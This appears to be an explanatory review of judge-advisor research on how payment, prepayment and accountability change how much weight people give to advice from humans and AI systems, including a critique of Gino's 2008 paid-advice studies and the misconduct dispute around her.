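# How stakes, incentives and accountability change the way people use advice

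## How the use of advice is measured, and what stakes might change

In psychology, advice taking means deciding how far to move from one's own initial judgment towards the judgment of another source, such as a colleague, a consultant, a statistical formula or an AI system. Psychologists have studied this decision in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly with numerical estimates, because these make it easy to measure how far people move. They have done less research on whether people move differently when more depends on the answer, for instance when they earn money for accuracy or will have to explain their answer afterwards.

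Take an official who must plan housing for refugees and expects 100,000 to arrive next year. An AI forecasting system gives a figure of 160,000. The official thinks it over and settles on 130,000. Those are the steps of a judge-advisor experiment, a design that goes back to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The judge (whoever makes the final estimate; courts have nothing to do with it) commits to a first estimate, sees the advisor's, and may then revise. From the three numbers researchers compute the weight of advice:

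weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For the official, the weight is 30,000 ÷ 60,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It is negative when the judge moves away from the advice, and researchers usually record negative weights as 0. Such cases are rare. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that over 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice.

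### How much weight advice deserves

Under two assumptions there is a correct answer. Suppose that neither the judge nor the advisor leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent, so that one being too high says nothing about the other. Write σ_J² and σ_A² for the error variances (the average squared miss) of judge and advisor. A final estimate that gives the advice weight w then has an error variance of (1 − w)²σ_J² + w²σ_A², and this is smallest when

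best weight = σ_J² ÷ (σ_J² + σ_A²)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same rule in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* by finding the true value that makes the two estimates most likely. The judge's variance is in the numerator, so advice deserves more weight when the judge is less accurate.

If the errors in the official's past forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 and the AI system's had a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 400 and 100. The best weight on the AI system's forecast is then 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, and the official should have said 148,000. The unit doesn't matter, because the weight depends only on the ratio. The errors of this weighted forecast have a standard deviation of about 8.9, compared with 10 for the AI system alone. Weighting the two forecasts equally, as the official did to reach 130,000, gives 11.2, which is worse than using the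 AI system's forecast alone but much better than the 20 from ignoring it.

Nobody in a ministry knows these variances, but Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting by perceived ability still works when judges make moderate mistakes about how much better or worse the advisor is. If the judge's error is 50% larger than the advisor's, this weighting is more accurate than a plain average even when the judge gets the ability gap wrong by 50%. When the gap is small or hard to see, the plain average is more accurate.

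The assumption of independence is easier to violate than it seems. If the official and the AI system both work from the same border counts, and those counts miss a mountain route, both estimates will be too low and no weighted average of them can correct the error. When two forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of 20, averaging their forecasts reduces it to 14.1 if the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.8, equal weighting is still best, but it only reduces the standard deviation to 19.0.

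People tend to mistake agreement for proof. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced with the help of an AI verdict. Half of them also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the technical data alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Seeing them agree still made people follow the overall verdict more often, while seeing them disagree had no effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. When teams started with the right answer, the AI misled them 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The problem grows when many organisations buy the same product. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance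 to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that organisations using the same system also share its weaknesses, so a second ministry's forecast may simply repeat the first.

### How much weight people give it

People usually give advice less weight than it deserves. Yaniv asked 30 students to date fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them each question again with another student's answer beside their own. Each final answer that was more accurate than average earned a shekel, about 30 US cents. The average weight of advice was 0.27, although the advisors were slightly more accurate than the students (off by 50 years on average, compared with 56). Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have been 0.44 on average.

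In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call this pattern egocentric discounting: people give their own estimate more weight than equally good advice. Yaniv's explanation is that people can inspect their own reasons but not the advisor's. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less knowledgeable half. This fits his explanation, since the more knowledgeable students presumably had more reasons to draw on.

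Discounting the advice made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. Their average error fell from 56 to 45 years once they had seen the advice, and adding 0.17 to the weight they gave it on every question would have cut the error by only another 3% to 6%. Most of the benefit comes from taking a second opinion into account at all. A bonus could therefore make people weigh advice better while barely improving their accuracy.

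The largest summary of such experiments is by Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. It pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people and arrives at an average weight of about 0.39. Signs of publication bias suggest that the true figure is somewhat lower. Only what the judges heard about the advisor's quality predicted the weight independently of everything else: they moved 32% of the way towards advisors presented as low in quality, 37% towards those presented neutrally and 48% towards those presented as high in quality. (Payment for accuracy dropped out as a predictor once the analysis took the other features into account.)

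The gap between 32% and 37% is too small to count as a difference, so people treat an advisor with no reputation about as badly as one with a poor reputation. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Giving a good advisor 48% of the weight is about right only if the judge is equally good. By the formula above, an advisor with half the judge's standard deviation should get 80%.

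When advisors were described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer they could in principle know, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Egocentric discounting may therefore be weaker for forecasts, such as the refugee forecast, than for the questions about dates and distances that are common in this literature.

A mean weight of 0.4 could come from ten people who each move 40% of the way to the advice, or from six who ignore it and four who adopt it completely. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out that individual weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Judges seem to decide first whether to keep their own estimate, adopt the advice or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. A low average can therefore be largely due to people who kept their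 own estimate.

How common each response is depends on the experiment. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, fitted this two-step model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the pattern varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. In four earlier experiments by Soll and Larrick, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, judges either kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's in close to half of all cases.

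A bonus might raise the average weight on advice by making compromisers think harder about the right proportion, or by moving a few people from keeping their own estimate to adopting the adviser's, without anyone weighing the advice more carefully. Himmelstein and Budescu found something like the second effect when they reanalysed experiments in which people favoured algorithmic over human advice. The preference came from people's initial choice among the three habits, and the weights compromisers chose contributed little.

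### Four things that go by the name of stakes

"High stakes" can mean at least four different things, and the official may face any of them without the others.

The ministry might pay a bonus for an accurate forecast. Laboratory studies use this kind of incentive most often because it is cheap and easy to vary. Yaniv's shekel bonus is an example. Such a bonus gives the judge a reason to be accurate and does very little else.

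The forecast itself might cost money. If the ministry has paid a consultancy a large sum for the figure of 160,000, the official may feel bound to use it. But the price alone does not make the figure more accurate, and the money is already spent whether or not the official uses it.

An error might harm other people. If an official plans too few shelter places, families sleep outdoors, and if the official plans too many, there is less money for other needs. These harms may not be equally bad, which makes it harder to measure how much the official relied on advice. An official who thinks a shortage is much worse than a surplus will sensibly plan for more than the most likely number. When the AI system advises 160,000, that caution looks like a high weight of advice, but it would have looked like reluctance to use the advice if the system had said 60,000.

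Finally, the official might have to justify the forecast to a minister or a parliamentary committee. Researchers call this accountability, and its several forms may have different effects. It gives people a reason to use advice besides accuracy. Yaniv cites work on accountants who sought advice on complex audits partly to make their decisions easier to justify, and notes that asking for advice also shares responsibility for the outcome. The official could similarly defend the forecast by citing the model's estimate of 160,000, even if that estimate was wrong.

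Experiments do not always separate the four. In *Raising the Stakes*, for example, Johnson (2025) raised the bonus and the danger to the imaginary patient together, so the result cannot be attributed to either one.

### Weighing more carefully, or only leaning more

The hopeful expectation about higher stakes is that people with more to lose make more effort. They compare the reasons behind the advice with their own, and so follow good advice and reject bad advice. Many institutions count on this when they assign a person to check a machine. The rival expectation is that stakes make people nervous about their own judgment, or eager for protection from blame, so they rely more on whatever advice is available. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models in which reliance depends on how correct the system seems, how correct people think they are themselves, and what the outcome is worth.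 Stakes enter these models through the value of the outcome, but this does not settle which expectation is right.

A higher weight of advice is consistent with both, and so is better accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Someone who follows it in 70 cases picked at random will get about 60 right, and someone who follows it in 90 cases picked at random will get about 70 right. The second person makes ten more correct decisions without being any better at judging when to trust the system. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) argues formally that correct decisions come from both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, so one cannot tell from a change in the total which of the two changed.

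The rate at which people follow advice does not, on its own, measure how well they use it. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI system is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. All their decisions are correct if they follow it only when it is right, but only a third are correct if they override it only when it is right.

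So the advice in a useful experiment must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and the researchers must count the two kinds of case separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme, due to Schemmer and colleagues, for studies in which people answer once before they see the advice. The informative cases are those where person and machine differ and one of them is right:

| First answer | AI advice | Person switches | Person keeps own answer |
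|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | Correct | Underreliance |

Overreliance is following advice that is worse than one's own judgment, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is better. Selective reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Much of the literature calls this "appropriate reliance", and researchers have only recently begun to measure it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured it by what people did. They excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

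With the cases separated, the two expectations come apart. If stakes make people more careful, overreliance should fall without a matching rise in underreliance. If stakes only make people lean, underreliance falls and overreliance rises. (A general retreat from the advice would show the reverse.)

The used-car experiment shows what the data look like when people simply lean on advice more, although Mishra and colleagues varied the display, not the stakes. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the barest display to 66.9% with the fullest, which added the partial verdicts and written explanations. People followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). These changes are almost exactly what one would see if people had simply agreed with the AI more, without getting better at judging its advice.

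The same test works for numerical estimates. In another of Yaniv's experiments, half the advice pointed from the judge's first estimate towards the truth and half in the opposite direction. The more knowledgeable judges were slightly selective in their use of advice. They gave helpful advice weights between 0.27 and 0.33 and unhelpful advice weights between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on how far the advice lay from their own estimate.

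Leaning on advice is not always a mistake. Someone who followed the AI on every car would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than the participants managed under any display. If a judge can't tell good advice from bad and the advisor is more accurate than the judge, following the advice more often is sensible. But doing so can't catch the advisor's errors, and officials are usually asked to review a forecast in order to catch them.

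## Paying judges for accuracy in advice experiments

Paying people for accurate answers is the easiest way to raise the stakes in a laboratory, and writers on advice often say that judges discount advice less when they earn money for good performance. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, treats this as an established finding, citing Dalal (2001) and Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004). Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) is also often cited for it. These works support the claim less well than the citations suggest.

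The payments are usually small. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, take an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger as typical. Students received a fixed $3.60 and could earn a bonus of one shekel (about 30 cents) for each good answer, as in Yaniv's experiment. The bonuses came to at most $4.50 for fifteen answers, and very little of that depended on how well students weighed the advice. If weighing it better raised the chance of each bonus by three percentage points, it would be worth about 14 cents over fifteen questions (15 × 30 cents × 0.03). Even if a bonus this small changes nothing, a large one might. Economists have tested some other psychological findings with much higher stakes by recruiting people in low-income countries, where the same number of dollars buys more.

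Payment rules also differ in what they reward, so two experiments can both pay for accuracy and still push people towards different ways of using advice. Gino paid 40 cents for each date within ten years of the truth. A judge might estimate 1900, hear 1960 from the advisor, and think that one of the two must be about right. Averaging them gives 1930, which earns nothing in either case, so this judge should pick whichever date seems more likely. Under a rule with heavy penalties for large errors, 1930 would be the better answer.

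### Backpack prices and a shared reward

Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal asked judges to estimate the prices of backpacks with expert advice. In the reward condition, as Gino describes it, the judges' pay depended on the accuracy of their estimates. The judges could give part of this potential reward to their advisors, and they divided it either before or after the task. Committing money for expert advice increased the use of the advice and the accuracy of the estimates.

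This design raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people use advice more when accuracy earns them money. Comparing judges who can earn a reward with judges who can't would test this, although in this experiment the reward also came with the power to share it. The second is whether people use advice more when they have already promised the advisor a share. Comparing judges who divide the reward beforehand with judges who divide it afterwards would test that. Payment for accuracy can't explain a difference between these two groups, because both receive it.

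The result Gino reports concerns the second question, and Gino calls it an effect of prepayment. Promising money in advance slightly weakens the judge's own incentive. A judge who has promised the advisor a third of a possible $30 is working for $20, while a judge who will divide the money later may still keep all of it. If the desire to earn more were the cause, we would expect judges who promised money in advance to try less hard, if anything. Yet Gino also cites the experiment for the broader claim that performance pay reduces discounting.

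Promising the advisor a share in advance may make judges use advice more because they take the price as a sign of quality, which would be reasonable when the advisor really is an expert. Gino objects that the experiment therefore can't separate the cost of advice from its apparent quality, and later found that people also use paid advice more when it is no better than free advice. The promise may also have led advisors to give better advice, which deserves more weight, since an advisor who is sure of a share has a reason to think harder.

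Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006), in *Mechanisms for Enhancing the Credibility of an Adviser*, looked at prepayment and shared interests as two separate ways to make an unfamiliar advisor more credible. Their participants, low-income Zimbabweans, played two rounds of the Monty Hall game, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the player may then switch to the remaining door. Participants who had bought advice on how to win were more likely to follow it than those who got it for free. There was only weak support for the idea that advisors are more persuasive when they benefit from the player's success. This suggests that in the backpack experiment, too, paying for advice mattered more than the advisor's interest in the result.

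In the second round, people who had paid for the advice were still more willing to follow it if it had seemed right in the first round, but this difference shrank if it had seemed wrong. One round of the Monty Hall game is poor evidence about an advisor, though, because a player who follows the best possible advice, which is to switch doors, still loses a third of the time.

The judges' gain in accuracy in the backpack experiment does not show that they weighed the advice more carefully. The advisors were experts, so almost any move towards their advice would have helped, even if the judges had simply decided to trust experts more.

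### What the other two citations add

Chang's (2014) thesis on conflicting expert advice, *Is It Best to Have It All*, lists Sniezek and Van Swol's experiment among those that used choice tasks instead of numerical estimates. In a choice task, judges usually answer a multiple-choice question. Researchers can count how often judges end up with the advisor's answer, but they cannot calculate a weight of advice, because that requires a numerical distance between the judge's answer and the advisor's. The count also does not distinguish judges who were persuaded from those who agreed with the advisor from the start.

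*Trust is a two way street*, a later article on persuasive advisors, cites this experiment for a finding unrelated to pay. Judges who trusted their advisors more were more likely to take the advice, and were more confident afterwards. Money might affect trust, for example if judges trust an advisor who shares their interest in the result. But the link between trust and advice-taking doesn't show that this happens, and testing it would require an experiment that varied the payment and measured both trust and advice-taking.

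Gino cites Dalal's thesis in support of the claim but doesn't give a measure or an effect size. Readers can learn from the citation that Dalal found a difference, but not whether judges moved 2% or 20% further towards the advice, or whether the advice was good enough to justify the move.

### Paid and unpaid studies compared

In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey and colleagues compared the many experiments that paid for accuracy with the many that did not. When they looked at one feature of the studies at a time, payment predicted the weight of advice. They then combined payment, the described quality of the advisor and the uncertainty of the estimate in one model, using 284 average weights from 117 datasets. In that model, payment by itself no longer predicted the weight of advice. The same was true when they looked only at advisors described in neutral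 terms, where only the uncertainty of the estimate still predicted it.

Bailey and colleagues could not obtain the data from the most cited experiment, by Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal, so they left it out of this comparison. Multiple-choice experiments don't qualify for the comparison.

Comparing across studies is risky because researchers don't assign payment at random but choose it along with the task, the participants and the advisors. In three Dutch studies in the meta-analysis, students estimated coffee sales without any bonus for accuracy and gave advice average weights of 0.51, 0.61 and 0.68. Yaniv's students, who could earn a bonus, gave it a weight of 0.27 when they dated historical events. The lower weight may not be due to the bonus, because coffee sales are inherently more uncertain than the date the Suez Canal opened, and people generally take more advice on uncertain matters.

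The weight people give advice varies a good deal even when nobody gets a bonus and the questions have definite answers. In one Australian study, students estimating rents gave advice a weight of 0.43, while older adults (average age 72) gave it 0.58. Differences this large could easily hide a modest effect of payment.

Statistical adjustment helps only with the features that someone has recorded. Bailey and colleagues recorded whether a study paid for accuracy but not how much, so a bonus of a few cents counts the same as a generous one. They estimate that about 57% of the variation in the weights was between different measurements within the same dataset, and about 43% was between studies. The variation within a dataset can't be used to estimate the effect of payment if the experiment paid all its participants in the same way. They also advise caution in interpreting any of their null results.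 They found no separate effect of the usual small bonuses, but this doesn't establish that pay has no effect.

Random assignment within one experiment avoids most of this. If chance decides which participants can earn a bonus, and all of them answer the same questions with the same advice, then the two groups differ systematically only in the bonus. (Yaniv's experiment can't serve as such a test, since every student could earn one. It does show that people go on discounting advice when they have a small financial reason not to.)

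The claim that performance pay increases advice-taking is therefore plausible but poorly supported. The best-known experiment behind it found an effect of committing money to an expert, and the largest comparison across studies found no effect of payment that could be separated from other differences. A substantial bonus may still make people take more advice, but neither result shows that people use advice better when they are paid to be right.

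### What pay does when the advice is poor

A reward might make people use advice more for several reasons. These all predict the same result when the advice is good, so the backpack experiment can't distinguish between them, but their predictions differ when the advice is poor. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of $20, and an advisor's errors are independent of the judge's and have a standard deviation of $60, the best weight on the advice is only 0.1. A judge who gives it a weight of 0.3 is already using it too much, though the same weight would be egocentric discounting if the advisor were as accurate as the judge.

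| Weight on the poor advice | Standard deviation of the judge's errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 |
| 0.1 | $19.00 |
| 0.3 | $22.80 |
| 0.5 | $31.60 |

If people respond to a reward because they want to be right, they should look harder for signs of the advisor's quality. Those who notice that the advisor is bad should reduce the weight they give the advice from 0.3 towards 0.1. So a bonus that made people take less advice could still have worked as intended. The general claim that incentives increase advice-taking excludes this possibility.

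A reward may instead make people doubt their own answers. With more to lose, they become less willing to rely on them and give more weight to advice, whether it is good or bad. A judge who gave bad advice a weight of 0.5 would do far worse than by ignoring it.

A third possibility is that people follow advice out of obligation, which requires an advisor who stands to gain. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied advisors who disclosed a conflict of interest, in this case an incentive to give biased advice. In six experiments, they showed that disclosure can reduce people's trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people feel obliged to satisfy the advisor's interests. People can therefore follow advice they doubt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source.

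It is less clear that obligation would have this effect in the backpack experiment. The advisor's share came out of a reward for accuracy, so following a bad estimate would have cost the advisor money too. A judge who realized this would see that being accurate was the best way to help the advisor. But a judge might still follow the advice because it felt rude to promise someone a share and then ignore them. Obligation should have very little effect when the advice is an old answer drawn from a pool, as in Gino's experiments, because no advisor is present to disappoint.

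Some evidence on bad advice comes from research on conformity. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, a participant judges the length of lines after hearing several confederates of the experimenter give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it with 210 participants, each in a group with five confederates, and randomly assigned some participants to earn money for correct answers. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% with it, so the money reduced the group's influence but did not eliminate it.

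Line lengths are easy to judge, and the effect of incentives seems to depend heavily on how easy the task is. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, varied both the incentive for accuracy and the difficulty of the task, again with confederates who gave wrong answers. When accuracy paid more, people followed the confederates less on an easy task but more on a difficult one. The result for difficult tasks appeared in both experiments that tested it.

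If self-doubt were the only cause, people would have followed others more on the easy task too, so they seem to have used their extra effort there to check the answer for themselves. On the difficult task, wanting to be right and doubting oneself are hard to tell apart. Someone who badly wants the right answer but can't see it has good reason to treat the agreement of several others as evidence, and can't know that they are all wrong.

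These experiments differ from judge-advisor experiments in two ways. A unanimous group is more persuasive than a single advisor, and people may go along with a group to avoid standing out. Paying them for accuracy gives them a reason to resist that pressure. Still, advice tasks such as dating a historical event or pricing an unfamiliar product are more like the difficult task than like comparing lines. If the pattern carries over, paying judges more would protect them from bad advice mainly on questions they could have answered themselves.

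## Advice that costs money against the same advice for free

People also have money at stake when they pay for advice. In the backpack-price experiment, judges may have taken the price as a sign of how good the expert advisors were. Gino therefore ran three experiments in which paid advice was no better than free advice, and people still gave the paid advice much more weight. Harvard University has since asked journals to retract four later papers by Gino over concerns about data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing.

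### Four dollars for fifteen answers

Seventy-three students in Study 1 estimated dates in US history, such as the year of the Cuban missile crisis. They dated 15 events alone, and before dating the same events again, they could get advice. They then repeated both steps with 15 new events. The advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other, and about half the students got the free offer first.

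For each question, Gino had picked one answer at random from those given by 50 people in an earlier session. Every student who took advice on that question saw the same answer, whether paid or free, and Gino told them where it came from. History majors could not take part in either session, so the advisors knew about as much as the students. Nobody learned the right answers during the experiment, so the students could not tell how good the advice was.

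The advice was a poor investment at $4. Students earned 40 cents for each date that was close enough, so the advice paid for itself only if it corrected at least ten answers. Anyone who could already date more than five of the 15 events closely enough would have lost money even on perfect advice. Still, 41 of the 73 students (56%) bought it, while 69 (95%) took it when it was free. Students who had already seen the free advice bought less often (46%) than those who got the paid offer first (67%), though this difference could be due to chance.

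Students gave an average weight of 0.72 to advice they bought and 0.46 to free advice. Advisors and students were about equally knowledgeable, so the best weight was around 0.5, which means the students used free advice about right and gave paid advice too much weight. If everyone's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 years, a weight of 0.46 reduces the standard deviation of the final errors to 14.2 years, and a weight of 0.72 reduces it only to 15.5. The buyers still did much better than if they had ignored the advice, not counting the $4.

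### Why paying might make people use advice more

Gino's preferred explanation is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't get back influence a decision. The economist Richard Thaler's example is a family with tickets to a basketball game on the night of a snowstorm. They are more likely to drive there if they paid $40 for the tickets than if the tickets were a gift, because staying home would mean writing off the $40. Similarly, using advice that cost $4 lets a student avoid admitting that the money was wasted.

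People may also take the price as a sign of quality. Expensive things are often better, and someone who has learned this from shopping might apply it to advice even after an experimenter explains that it comes from a random student.

The last explanation is selection. The students who bought advice may have been those least sure of their answers, who would have relied on any advice. In that case, the price affected whose answers went into the average but not how anyone used the advice.

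Gino's later experiments differ from Study 1 mainly in how people came to have paid or free advice:

| Experiment | How people got the advice | Weight of free advice | Weight of paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, everyone who took advice | Own choice | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Study 1, buyers offered free advice first | Own choice | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Study 1, buyers offered paid advice first | Own choice | 0.42 | 0.74 |
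| Study 2 | Automatically | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Study 3, price $1 | Own choice, then a coin toss for who pays | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Study 3, price $2 | Own choice, then a coin toss for who pays | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Selection explains the results poorly even in Study 1. The buyers used free advice no more than other students did, and if anything slightly less. Everyone who took free advice gave it a weight of 0.49 when it came first and 0.44 when it came second, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 among the buyers. Gino also asked the students for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true date, and the buyers' ranges were not reliably wider than the non-buyers'.

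A subtler kind of selection is still possible. Students decided whether to buy advice after answering the questions once, so some may have bought it because that particular set seemed hard. Gino therefore estimated the effect of paying while holding the width of the range constant. Paying still added about 0.25 to the weight on advice. Each extra year of width added about 0.001, so the range would have to be roughly 250 years wider to have the same effect, and all the events fell within the last 400 years.

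In Study 2, participants did not choose whether to get advice. All 88 automatically received advice on both sets of questions and were charged $4 for one set, and they still gave the paid advice more weight. Since everyone paid the same $4 and received both sets, the charge only marked which advice was paid and which was free. This rules out selection, but all participants knew from the start that they would pay for only one set of advice, so some may have guessed what the experimenter was looking for and acted accordingly.

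### A coin toss to decide who pays

Study 3 has the best design of the three. Gino asked 168 people to date ten events, then offered them advice on all ten, with a coin toss to decide whether they had to pay for it. The price was $2 for half of them, of whom 36 (43%) wanted the advice, and $1 for the other half, of whom 44 (52%) did. Everyone who said yes had accepted the risk of paying, so those who lost the toss differed from those who won it only by chance. Each person also saw only one kind of advice, which made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. At both prices, people who had to pay gave the advice more weight than those who got it free.

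Gino reasoned that if sunk costs were responsible, a higher price should have a larger effect. People who paid $2 did give the advice more weight than people who paid $1 (0.65 against 0.51). But people who won the toss and paid nothing showed a similar gap (0.47 in the $2 group against 0.38 in the $1 group), which sunk costs can't explain because these people hadn't spent any money. People willing to risk $2 may value advice more than people willing to risk $1, or the higher price may have made the advice seem better.

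The fairer test is how much paying increased the use of advice within each group. The increase was 0.18 at $2 and 0.13 at $1, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = .45). With 13 to 23 people per cell, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference of that size. So Study 3 supports the claim that paying increases the use of advice much better than it supports the claim that the amount matters.

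To test the rival explanation, that people take price as a sign of quality, Gino had people rate the accuracy of each piece of advice from 1 to 7 before they gave their final answers. The ratings had practically no correlation with the weight of advice (r = .02), which Gino took as evidence against this explanation. The evidence is weak, because people generally move further towards advice they believe in, as the studies of advisor reputation show, so ratings unrelated to what people did probably measured their beliefs badly. A more direct test would be whether people who paid for the advice rated it more accurate than people who got it for free, but Gino does not report this.

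She also tested cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's behaviour. A buyer who suspects that the advice is useless might escape this discomfort by deciding that it is good. Participants rated statements such as "After I bought the advice I resented it", but their answers didn't predict how much weight they gave the advice either. Sunk cost is the explanation Gino could not rule out, but she had no direct evidence for it.

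### Counting questions or counting people

Gino's main test in Study 1 produced a t value of 11.82 with 58 degrees of freedom. A t value is a difference divided by its margin of uncertainty, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant, so 11.82 looks very strong. The degrees of freedom show that Gino's data points were averages for each question. Each of the 30 questions had one average weight for paid advice and one for free advice, which makes 60 numbers, and subtracting one for each of the two overall means leaves 58. The t value confirms this, because standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09 with 30 questions each give an uncertainty of 0.022, and the difference of 0.26 divided by 0.022 is about 11.8.

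This test shows that the difference would probably appear again if the same students answered other questions, but it is much weaker evidence about other students. If a third of the buyers adopted paid advice outright and the rest ignored the price, the average weight would rise on nearly every question and the test would give a very large t value, even though the whole effect came from about 14 people.

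Generalising to other people requires treating each person as a single observation. Gino did this for the buyers in Study 1, comparing each buyer's use of paid advice with their use of free advice, and called it the core test of her hypothesis. The result was F(1,8) = 9.93, p = .014, equivalent to a t value of about 3.2. If the price made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 70 experiments.

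With two groups (free first and paid first), 8 degrees of freedom mean that only about ten people were in the analysis, although 41 bought advice. The rest were probably dropped because this kind of analysis excludes anyone with a missing value, and the weight is undefined whenever the advice equals the first estimate. Students who took advice answered 1,650 questions with it, but another of Gino's analyses covers only 1,520 answers, which suggests that about 8% of the weights were missing. At that rate, few people would answer 30 questions without a missing weight. When Gino also removed the cases in which the final estimate fell outside the usual range, the degrees of freedom dropped to 6, or eight people, and the p value rose to .031.

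Those ten are also a selected group, because they are the people whose guesses never coincided with the advice, and they may have known fewer dates than the others. The corresponding test in Study 2 has 18 degrees of freedom, which implies that it included about 20 of the 88 participants (F = 7.33, p = .014). Gino's estimate that paying added 0.25 has a t value of 10.49. But her model, as she describes it, allows people to differ in how much they use advice in general and not in how they react to the price, so the t value overstates the certainty in much the same way.

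Study 3 holds up best. Its test of paying against not paying has 64 degrees of freedom, so it includes most of the 80 people who took advice, and gives F = 9.57, p = .003. Taken at face value, the three experiments are moderately strong evidence that paying matters, but they fall short of the near-certainty that a t value of 11.82 suggests.

### The standing of the 2008 paper

The results are hard to take at face value. In June 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, the behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada, began to publish evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino had co-written (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*). They had sent a report to Harvard Business School in 2021. Harvard investigated for 18 months, put Gino on leave and requested retractions of the four papers (Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, *About 'Many Co-Authors'*). Carapezza (2025)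 reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* that the university had revoked her tenure.

Gino rejects the allegations and sued Harvard in 2023. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims. The judge wrote that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" but stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*).

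Gino has asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one claim, for breach of contract. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports her argument that three of the four papers were too old under Harvard's own six-year limit. She also says that the finding on the fourth relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with. In a pending counterclaim, Harvard alleges that she submitted a falsified dataset in her defence. She denies that too (Poets&Quants, 2025).

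The 2008 paper on paid advice is not one of the four papers, which appeared in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. Simonsohn and his colleagues wrote that they believed many more of her papers contain fake data, "perhaps dozens", but their post did not list any. Nobody seems to have publicly examined the 2008 data.

The Many Co-Authors project was the best opportunity to learn more about the data in Gino's 2008 paper. Bazerman and five of Gino's other co-authors asked all 143 of her co-authors to report who had collected the data for each joint study and whether they had seen the raw files themselves. Gino wrote the 2008 paper alone, so there was no co-author to ask. The organisers also sent Gino a spreadsheet to fill in, but the project's page for this paper, *Paper #136*, has no statement from her.

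The coin-toss experiment also seems to have no published replication. Researchers have begun to repeat some of Gino's other work. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, repeated an experiment on how people judge unethical behaviour. The coin-toss experiment would be cheap to run again with several hundred people, and until somebody does, the figures of 0.72 and 0.46 are best treated as unconfirmed.

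### Independent evidence on prepayment

The main support from other researchers comes from the Monty Hall experiment that Patt and colleagues ran in Zimbabwe, with different people and a very different task. However, the players who bought advice may have been those who most wanted it, so selection may explain part of the difference between paid and free advice.

Paying had less effect after advice that had seemed wrong. This fits the idea that people take price as a sign of quality, because a bad result undermines that sign. The sunk-cost explanation fits less easily, since the money was spent whatever happened in the first round. Patt and colleagues treat prepayment as a way to make an unfamiliar advisor credible, and in their game the added credibility helped because following correct advice improved a player's chances. In Gino's experiments, the same tendency led people to give paid advice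 more weight than was best.

### When the advisor is the one who gets the money

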